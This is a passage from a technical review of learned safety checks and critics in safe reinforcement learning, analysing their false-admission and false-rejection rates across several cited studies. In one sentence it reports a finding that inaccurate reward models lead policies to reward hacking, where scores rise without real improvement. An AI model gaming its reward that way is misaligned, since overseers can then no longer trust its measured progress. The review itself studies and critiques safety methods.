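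Saunders and colleagues' formula for the human time needed to train a check is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the check needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

ρ is 1/u, so it grows as the agent becomes safer. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes and ρ was around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

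0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds,

or about 110 days of uninterrupted work, to teach the check one very simple rule.

Testing the check has the same problem. The earlier test for an A below 2 percent needs 149 unsafe proposals. With ρ at 166, the agent produces these in about 25,000 observations, which a person could label in 5.5 hours. With ρ at 100,000, it takes 14.9 million observations, which would take 138 days to label. The check might be equally good in both cases, but once the agent is safe, its designer can hardly measure A. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter for a drifting car made heavy corrections early in training and few later, so the late stages provided little evidence about how well it would handle a bad proposal.

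The formula assumes that a person looks at every observation. Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this, such as calling the human only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. They also propose agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. This reduces the human time needed to collect unsafe examples, but the mix of examples may differ from what an ordinary agent would propose later.

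According to the 2018 version, labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours. At this rate, supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 500 hours. The 2018 version gives 125 hours, which is actually the number of four-hour sessions.

### Two ways of collecting the training data

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to get a better safety check from less human time. They compared training data from a model-based agent, which learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, and a model-free agent, which learns directly from rewards. The task was Island Navigation, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water.

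A "positive" here is an action the check should block. Recall is therefore 1 − A, and precision is the share of rejections that were correct. The R columns below are approximate, calculated from precision, recall and the paper's accuracy figures.

| Steps with human labels | Model-based: precision | Recall | R | Model-free: precision | Recall | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.4% | 100% | 44% | 53% | 98% | 81% |
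| 750 | 80% | 92% | 22% | 52% | 100% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 100% | 21% | 70% | 96% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78% | 100% | 28% |

The model-based and model-free checks were about equally good at catching unsafe actions. Prakash and colleagues write that the model-based check had the higher recall on average, but their own figures are 98.0 percent for it and 98.5 percent for the model-free check. The model-based check did make fewer false rejections. With 1,000 labeled steps, it rejected about half as many safe actions as the model-free check.

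The same figures imply that roughly half of the test examples were unsafe. An exploring agent may propose unsafe actions far less often. If 1 percent of its proposed actions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the precision of the model-based check with 1,000 steps would fall from 81 to about 5 percent.

The error rates probably changed during training. Prakash and colleagues used checks trained on 1,000 labeled steps and counted how often the agents entered the water as they learned. The model-based agent, which switched to model-free learning after 200 episodes, entered the water 22 times with a check and 100 times without one. The purely model-free agent entered it 157 times with a check and 188 times without one. If each agent used the check trained on its own kind of data, one check had missed nothing in its test and the other had missed 4 percent, so both apparently did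 much worse during exploration.

We can't calculate A from these counts, because Prakash and colleagues do not report attempts, and an agent may make more attempts when a check keeps it out of the water. Small test sets could also explain some of the gap. Still, 22 falls with a check that scored 100 percent recall are hard to reconcile with an A near zero. Prakash and colleagues say that blocking every unsafe action is very difficult, especially in states the agent has never encountered.

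### Errors measured over the course of training

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to track both A and R of an action-blocking check throughout an agent's training, but several measure something close to it.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tracked the error of safety critics in two standard algorithms by comparing the critic's estimate of future cost, at points during training, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. This happens because an agent that minimises estimated cost favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates, even if the critic's errors average zero. For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic estimates each at 9 or 11 with equal probability. If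 the algorithm always picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate averages 9.5. These critics guide the policy instead of blocking actions, and their average bias doesn't determine the false-admission rate, which depends on how many unsafe actions fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* comes closest to providing the missing measurement. Its learned judge rewards a language model for harmless responses, and two other models label the responses only for measurement. The main one labels all 76,800 responses in each run. One measure, close to A, is the share of harmful responses to harmful prompts that the judge confidently misses. The other, close to uA, divides the same misses by all responses to harmful prompts. Comparing the first 50 training steps with a later window distinguishes concentration from escape, and a human audit is used to settle the unclear cases.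 Harm that the labelling models also miss is not counted.

Errors don't have to grow as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a learned judge scored a small language model's answers, and an answer key showed which of the 25,600 samples in each run were correct. The gap between the judge's average score and the true accuracy stayed flat over training, with the judge slightly too cautious throughout. However, the judge was checking correctness rather than safety, and a flat average gap can hide changes in the false rejection and false admission rates that cancel out.

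Other results that Gupta and Joshi review are mixed. In a comparison between models rather than stages of training, one checker rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. The share it accepted, its equivalent of A, was therefore 32 percent for the weak model and 83 percent for the strong one. In a training study, a weak judge of medical answers credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on, and the share of these new credits that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 percent. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, and they note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

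### Testing a check while the agent changes

A single A for a whole run combines stages that may differ greatly. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a safety check, the number of attempts should be reported too, because an A of 25 percent based on four attempts means very little. A new stage should also begin whenever the check is updated. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first update came after 1,000 episodes, and the agent's reward dropped because it effectively faced a different environment. Its proposals then changed as it adapted, so a test from just before the update would not have described the new check or the new proposals.

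Old test sets can be misleading even when they are large. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that models that accurately scored other systems' outputs, but not those of the policy in training, tended to cause reward hacking, where the score rises without real improvement. Comparing several models can also miss errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), a follow-up to the 2017 study, trains a group of checks to estimate uncertainty, and their disagreement could show when to bring back the human. But in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the learned score kept rising while the agent's true success rate peaked and then fell, and scores from several models trained on different parts of the data all rose together.

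Breaking errors down by type of hazard shows where to look for their causes. Ju and colleagues' critic, for instance, predicted falls about 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) examines the recorded runs that ended in a mistake. In a cart-and-pole task, the safety policy was already in control every time, so the system had detected the danger but switched to that policy too late. The paper attributes this to states on which the safety policy had had little training. The number of mistakes also varied widely between safety policies. One had none in three training runs, and the worst had more than 25.

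Rare unsafe examples are worth keeping because a safer agent stops producing them, and a check that continues to learn may forget them. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot's safety critic on a large store of past experience that retains unsafe and nearly unsafe cases from earlier policies. They also train the filter on random proposals as well as recorded ones, so its training includes some actions that the current policy never suggests. Gao and colleagues instead keep only the unsafe states from the previous policy, so that the memory matches the agent's current behaviour. That suits an agent whose dangers have changed permanently, but the Pong agent kept returning to its old ones.

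Stored examples also make the check easier to retest. The designer can use them to estimate the admission rate for each type of hazard, then weight each rate by how often that type occurs among the agent's latest unsafe proposals. This works only for types that are in the store. A designer who had stored only familiar examples would estimate A at 1 percent in all three columns of the table at the start of this section, although it is 25.5 percent in two of them.

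## What experiments with safety critics show

A safety critic learns from failures that occur during training, so it can keep learning as the agent's proposals change. This makes it cheaper than a check trained on human labels, but its scores depend heavily on which agent produced the failures.

### Learning from later failures

A critic has to judge an action by what happens many steps afterwards. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs with a rule that carries the effect of a failure backwards one step at a time:

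- if state s is a failure, Q(s, a) = 1;
- otherwise, Q(s, a) = γ × the average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's next action, and γ is the discount. The check blocks every action that scores above a threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that accelerating near the edge sends the cart straight over it. Accelerating there scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If an agent that approaches the edge then accelerates half the time and otherwise stops safely, approaching scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41. If a more careful agent accelerates only 5 percent of the time, approaching scores about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.3, a critic trained on the first agent's data rejects the approach, while one trained on the second agent's admits it.

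Srinivasan and colleagues warn that old data from a reckless policy makes the critic overestimate risk, because even cautious actions in that data are followed by risky ones. They therefore train the critic on episodes in which it screens the agent's actions. If the critic always blocks accelerating near the edge, it gives approaching the edge a risk score close to zero. This avoids needless rejections, but the low score is right only as long as the critic keeps blocking the acceleration.

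The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, then learns a new task while the critic screens its actions. The pseudocode for this second phase updates the policy but not the critic, so the critic's error rates can change as the policy moves away from its behaviour in the first phase. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a five-fingered hand. They report faster learning and substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than with earlier methods.

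### Deliberately overestimating risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to prevent false admissions by making the critic overestimate the probability of failure. They choose Q to minimise

w × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the current policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

The first term, with weight w, raises the scores of actions the policy would choose now and lowers the scores of actions already in the data. The last term fits Q to the observed failures, using targets from a backward rule like the one above.

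A simple case shows how much the scores move. Suppose that the critic can set the score of each action in a state independently. Let π be the share of the current policy's choices that an action makes up, and d its share of the recorded actions in that state. The terms that contain its score are then

w(d − π)Q + ½d(Q − target)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = target + w(π/d − 1).

With the paper's w of 0.5, an action that makes up 2 percent of the data but 4 percent of the policy's current choices scores 0.5 above its target. This is useful against reward-driven search, because an action's estimated risk rises as soon as the agent starts to favour it, even before it causes a failure. But an action that makes up 4 percent of the data and only 2 percent of current choices scores 0.25 below its target. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices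 but can still underestimate the risk of a particular action. The formula is only a rough guide, because a real network adjusts many scores together and Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap them at 1.

The rejection threshold depends on how often the agent has failed recently:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − V),

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. In the main experiments γ was 0.99 and χ was 0.03. If the agent failed in 1 percent of the previous episodes, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If it failed in more than 3 percent, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass.

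After a rejection, the agent draws another action from its policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. Because the threshold is so strict, the ranking of the candidates probably matters more than the threshold. Choosing the lowest of many scores favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If 100 candidates were equally dangerous and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score would be about 0.25 too low on average. Offsetting this bias alone requires some deliberate pessimism in the critic's scores.

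### A guarantee that is too loose to use

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy fails in an episode with a probability of at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·m/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk that the new actions add. The limit on how much the policy may change in one update is δ. The last quantity, m, is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. The formula reflects the sensible idea that small policy updates and a pessimistic critic should keep failures rare.

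With the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the theorem gives no useful limit on the probability of failure. The last term is about 1,400 × m, and the only limit on m that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can give in advance is 2, so the term could be as large as about 2,800. To cancel that, Δ would have to be about 28, but the critic's scores can't exceed 1. The last term drops below 1 only if m is below about 0.0007.

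The proof also assumes that every action the agent carries out has passed the threshold. This is false when the agent carries out the least risky of 100 rejected actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. They covered five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs. The researchers compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward penalty for failure, a standard constrained algorithm (CPO), and a group of 20 safety critics that were not deliberately pessimistic. Each result is an average over four training runs.

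The new method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its task reward was similar or better. CPO and the group of critics also came close to zero failures, but later in training. A stricter χ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ at zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training.

It is less clear whether the pessimism caused the improvement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, even though a hundredfold increase in w makes the overestimate a hundred times larger in the simple formula above. The cap on the scores could remove much of that difference, or the ranking of candidates may have accounted for most of the improvement.

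### More caution where the critic is uncertain

A critic that overestimates risk everywhere rejects safe actions too. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to limit the pessimism to actions that are unfamiliar or look costly. Their critic predicts the total future cost of an action instead of a probability of failure. For each recorded example they estimate a number v, which is high if a small change to that example would shift the critic's parameters a lot. The pessimism for that example then gets the weight

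log(1 + v),

and double that if its predicted cost is above the average of the current batch. A familiar example with v = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1. An unfamiliar, costly one with v = 9 gets 4.6.

The training formula printed by Bethell and colleagues doesn't match this description. They want to raise the estimated cost of untried actions, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do, but minimising the formula would lower that estimate relative to the estimate for recorded actions. If their code follows the formula, the critic is less cautious about untried actions than they intended.

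A second step makes the critic less uncertain. It gives each of the most uncertain examples a new target, the average cost of its nearest neighbours in the data, with closer neighbours counting more. If an action lies one unit from a recorded action that cost nothing and three units from one that cost 0.2, its target is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. This removes needless caution if costs change smoothly. But if the action leads into a hazard, the averaged cost is far too low, which makes a false admission more likely. Limiting how far each update can move the critic reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

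The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks. In four, a car drives to a goal or presses the correct button while avoiding hazards. In FetchReach, a robot arm must reach a point without moving too fast or too jerkily, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The table shows average cost and reward per episode during training, over five runs. "Ordinary" is a critic without deliberate pessimism, and "conservative" is one based on the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

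| Task | Cost limit | Cost, ordinary | Cost, conservative | Cost, new | Reward, ordinary | Reward, conservative | Reward, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 6.60 | 6.56 | 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 7.54 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 | 5.12 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 2.48 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
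| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 1.98 | −1.53 | 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 3.19 | 4.13 | 3.76 |

The new critic had a lower cost and a higher reward than the conservative critic in CarGoal2, CarButton2 and FetchReach. This supports the claim that some of the conservative critic's caution was needless. However, many of the cost differences are small compared with the variation in the results. In CarButton2, for example, the cost was 6.32 ± 2.23 for the new critic and 6.49 ± 3.19 for the conservative one. The new critic's average cost was also above the limit in four of the six tasks.

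The paper's headline figure, a reduction in violations of about 40 percent, comes from CarButton1, where the cost was 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism and 6.02 for one with the new critic. Both older critics had lower costs than the new one on this task. The figure therefore shows that using the new critic is safer than using no safety mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the new critic is less cautious than other critics without being less safe.

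Bethell and colleagues also report that their new critic had 83 percent less error in the cost gradient than the ordinary critic. The gradient describes how quickly the predicted cost changes from one place to the next, and an accurate one helps the agent learn which way to steer. They measured this error only in CarGoal2, where the mean squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. Compared with the conservative critic, the reduction would be 95 percent.

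But if a critic's estimates are all too low by the same amount, its gradient is exactly right and the check can still admit many actions it should reject. The conservative critic was better than the new one at separating hazardous areas from safe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08.

### What cost and reward leave open

After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten more times. The results from the two button tasks show why a low cost is hard to interpret.

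| Critic | CarButton1: success | CarButton1: cost | CarButton2: success | CarButton2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Conservative | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| New | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

With the ordinary critic, the agent in CarButton2 had no violations and never pressed the right button. The check may have rejected nearly every action, which would make R, the share of safe actions rejected, very high. But the critic is also part of the policy's training objective, so the agent may have learned to avoid both the hazards and the buttons. In that case the check might have rejected nothing, and R could be zero.

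Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic both to screen actions and to train the policy, so a drop in failures doesn't show that A, the share of unsafe actions the critic admits, has fallen. The policy may instead be proposing safer actions.

If the fallback is reliable and every episode starts in a recoverable state, every failed episode must contain at least one false admission. The number of failed episodes is therefore a lower bound on the number of episodes with a false admission.

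Reward is even harder to trace to R. A check lowers reward both when it wrongly blocks a safe shortcut and when it correctly blocks an unsafe one. In CarButton1, the new critic's agent finished every run, while the conservative critic's agent finished 70 percent and incurred half the cost. Without knowing which actions each check rejected, a reader can't tell how much of the difference came from fewer false rejections and how much from more false admissions. Both papers' experiments ran in simulators, so the researchers could have replayed rejected actions to find out.

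### Measuring both errors in a walking robot

Ju and colleagues measured errors in both directions for their critic, which predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. They tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise, although their list of settings gives 5. An example followed by a fall n steps later has 0.95ⁿ times the weight of a safe one, so a fall 25 steps away has a weight of 0.28.

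To keep the critic from forgetting falls as they become rarer, Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 80 percent of every training batch from the unsafe one. This also inflates the risk scores, which makes the critic stricter, much as a high weight on false admissions would. By Elkan's correction for a changed share of unsafe actions, a 50 percent risk in such a batch corresponds to about 0.25 percent when only 1 percent of real examples are unsafe. This calculation ignores the lower weight given to distant falls.

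Five critics make each prediction, and the check averages the two most pessimistic. If the proposed action would reduce the predicted safety too much, a filter shifts the action in the direction that raises safety fastest. The size of the shift is

shortfall / (g² + σ²/1,000) × g,

where the shortfall is how far the action misses the safety condition, g is how steeply safety changes with the action, and σ is the disagreement among the five critics. More disagreement makes the correction smaller. With g = 1 and σ = 0.3 the effect is negligible, but with g = 0.01 the filter makes only about half of the full correction. The pessimistic average and this term therefore work against each other in places where the critics are unsure and their predictions are nearly flat.

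An alternative version of the critic shows how a false rejection can arise. It used a standard model of the robot to predict the next state, then scored that prediction. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted state's score dropped sharply to about 0.5 and the filter corrected the robot's actions, but the score of the actual next state stayed close to 1. Ju and colleagues chose the version that scores the state and action directly, which handled pushes better, although the model-based version did better when random noise often disturbed the actions.

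To test their predictions, the researchers compared the critic with their own implementation of SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall learns from runs of fixed length and treats the first two thirds of a run as safe and the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe.

| | Critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | Critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
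| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Reported accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Average warning before a fall, in steps | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

Ju and colleagues call the first row, which resembles A, the false positive rate and the second, which resembles R, the false negative rate. "Positive" here therefore means safe, but elsewhere in the paper "false negatives" seems to mean missed dangers.

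The accuracy figures do not fit the error rates. On flat ground, the critic misclassifies 8.0 percent of unsafe episodes and 7.4 percent of safe ones, so its accuracy should be between 92.0 and 92.6 percent, whatever the mix of episodes. The reported figure is 61.6 percent. If both rates were instead shares of all episodes, the accuracy would be 84.6 percent, which doesn't match either. The other three columns have the same problem. Either accuracy was not calculated as the paper defines it, or some of the figures are wrong.

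The rates also count episodes rather than actions, and they use only the last five steps of each episode. In an unsafe episode, those steps are the final tenth of a second before the fall, when the danger is easiest to recognise and may be impossible to avoid. The false-admission rate for earlier actions could be much higher. In a safe episode, the rates leave out any false alarm before the last five steps. A ten-second run has 100 five-step stretches. If each had an independent 7.4 percent chance of a false alarm, practically every safe run would contain at least one. At SafeFall's 1.6 percent, about 80 percent of safe runs would. Alarms tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, but they could still be far above the figures in the table.

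### Is the stricter critic worth its false alarms?

Ju and colleagues argue that extra false alarms are acceptable because a missed fall is worse. The break-even formula for two checks shows when this is true. On flat ground, the critic is the better choice if a missed fall costs more than

(share of safe episodes / share of unsafe episodes) × (7.4 − 1.6) / (16.8 − 8.0)

times as much as a false alarm. If a tenth of episodes are unsafe, the ratio is about 6. If one in a hundred is unsafe, it is about 65. The results on uneven ground give almost the same ratios. A fall can easily be 65 times as bad as a small, unnecessary correction to a leg movement, so the argument is reasonable for this filter. It would be weaker for a check that stops the robot at every alarm, and it weakens further as the robot learns to fall less often.

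The comparison doesn't show that the critic is better at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones. Each predictor appears with only one threshold, and the one with fewer missed falls has more false alarms on both kinds of ground. A stricter threshold might have given SafeFall a similar balance, or it might not have helped, because SafeFall's scores tend to drop suddenly just before a fall. Only the full curve of A against R would settle this. The longer warning is better evidence for the critic, but it also depends on the threshold and counts only the falls that each predictor detected.

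Ju and colleagues also trained robots with each predictor as the safety critic. The results were similar when noise disturbed the robots' actions. When the robots received strong pushes, especially on uneven ground, the receding-horizon critic led to more successful runs. An earlier warning may explain this, because it gives the filter more time to make small corrections.

### Danger detected too late

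A warning prevents a failure only if the safety policy still has time to act. In the cart-and-pole test of *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the switch to that policy came too late every time.

The same thing happens if the cart's check admits an acceleration at speed 5 with 20 free cells ahead. The cart is then at speed 6 with 14 cells left and needs 15 to stop. If the agent keeps proposing to accelerate and the check now rejects every proposal, the cart brakes five times and still falls. The check has rejected five of the six unsafe proposals, so A over the whole run is 17 percent. Among proposals made while the cart could still stop, only one was unsafe and the check admitted it, so A is 100 percent.

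The designer could lower the threshold so that the check intervenes sooner, but this would cause more false rejections. A better fallback can sometimes solve the problem without adding false rejections. In the 2025 study, for example, the safety policy was poorly trained, and more training might have let it recover after the same switch. The check's earlier admissions would then have been correct under the definition of an unsafe action used here, and A would have fallen without any change to the check.

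A designer can find out which remedy is needed by recording the state at the first rejection before each failure and running the best available fallback from that state in a simulator. If that fallback succeeds, the one in use was too weak. If it also fails, the check has to intervene earlier.
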